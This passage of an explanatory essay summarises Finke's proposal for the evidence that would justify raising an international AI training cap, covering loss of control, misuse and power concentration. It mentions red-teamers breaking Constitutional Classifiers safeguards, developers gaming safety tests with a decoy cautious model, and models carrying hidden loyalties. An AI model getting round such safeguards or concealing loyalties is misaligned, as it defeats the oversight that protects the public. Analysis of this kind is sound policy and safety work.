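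The best evidence for ending limits aimed at loss of control would be an ability to predict what a model will do in situations its developers haven't tested. In one version Finke describes, researchers could list all the concepts a model uses and show that these explain its answers. In the other, they could extract the algorithm a network has learned and prove mathematically that it meets a safety requirement. The second test would have to involve AI with much of the economic value of an unrestricted system, since otherwise a company could pass by proving that something as simple as a calculator is safe. Many developers doubt that anyone can produce such proofs for powerful AI.

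A council of experts could judge the evidence instead. Finke suggests asking how likely human extinction would be over the next 25 years with the agreement and without it. As printed, the paper proposes ending the agreement if the agreement makes extinction substantially less likely, which must be the reverse of what Finke means. Even with the wording corrected, a government might not accept the council's answer, because it might care more about unemployment than extinction or be willing to take a bigger risk than the council would.

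The track record that MIRI wants would also come from models below the cap, and methods that work on those could fail on stronger ones. Raising the cap gradually would reduce this problem. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP takes five steps if no step more than triples the cap. At one step a year, researchers would have a year to study each generation of models before anyone could train the next.

For misuse, the parties would want evidence that determined people can't get dangerous help from AI. Finke's example is *Constitutional Classifiers*, a 2025 paper on safeguards that block harmful answers. Testers attacked the safeguards for about 3,000 hours, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. In a later public challenge, several people succeeded within five days. A condition for relaxing limits would therefore have to specify how many people attack the safeguards and for how long.

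Such a test covers only models that stay on a company's servers. Before relaxing limits on publishing weights, governments would need evidence about society's defences. They could measure how quickly hospitals install software fixes, or how long it takes to produce and distribute a vaccine against a new virus.

No laboratory test can measure the risk that AI will concentrate power. Finke suggests that each government might have to submit a report on how it would handle advanced AI at home and abroad, but a government planning to dominate its neighbours could still write a convincing one. Better evidence would be that inspectors can enter military data centres, that several countries can stop a dangerous project, and that outsiders have checked the leading models for hidden loyalties.

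Unlike a mathematical proof, those arrangements can also disappear after an election, for example if a new president expels the inspectors. A condition about power therefore has to remain true after the cap rises, and the parties need a way to lower the cap again if the condition stops holding. Even lowering the cap wouldn't remove the models trained while it was higher.

### Why one test can't stand in for another

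A model that always does exactly what its user wants would pass a perfect test for loss of control, but a terrorist could use it to design a pathogen. If the developer adds safeguards that nobody outside the company can get past, the model would also pass a test for misuse. But the company's owners, or a government that takes over the company, could still turn the safeguards off for themselves. Solving the control problem may make this danger worse, since a would-be dictator needs AI that obeys.

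Conversely, ten countries could share control of a model so evenly that none could dominate the others, and still be unable to stop it from pursuing goals of its own.

Suppose each of the three dangers has a 60% chance of being solved within five years, independently of the others. The chance of solving all three in that time is 22%. If solving any one of them were enough to lift the cap, the chance of lifting it would be 94%, but in about three-quarters of those cases at least one other danger would remain. Finke's plan requires conditions to be met for all three, which is safer but could leave the cap in place long after most members had what they wanted from it.

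Governments could shorten the wait by tying each condition to a particular limit. For example, they could lift a delay on publishing model weights once vaccines were better and software fixes faster, but keep the training cap until researchers knew how to control stronger models. This works only where a limit serves one purpose. If a government also relies on the training cap to keep a rival from becoming dominant, progress in controlling AI won't be enough to persuade it to raise the cap.

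### Companies that aim at the test

Finke expects companies to work hard to meet a relaxation condition, whatever its purpose, because they have so much to gain from a higher cap. Repeated attempts would be enough to pass a weak test. If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing by luck and companies submit 20 such models, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The organisation could limit the number of attempts, keep its questions secret and pay outside testers for each failure they find.

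A company could also build one very cautious model to pass the test, then train a different one for its customers. To prevent this, the organisation would have to test the company's method for making models safe, for example by having another team apply it to a new model.

Pressure can also come from companies that want to keep the cap because they lead under it. They could pay for research that casts doubt on every safety result. The organisation would therefore need its own money and laboratories so that it didn't have to rely on evidence from either side.

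Finally, the parties have to decide whose cap rises. The most careful developer will probably be the first to produce convincing evidence of safety, but raising the cap for everyone would also let careless developers train more powerful models. Raising it only for developers that had produced such evidence would avoid this, but it would give the first to qualify a temporary monopoly on the best AI. The treaty could require that developer to share its safety methods before using the higher cap, which would help competitors qualify sooner and shorten the monopoly.
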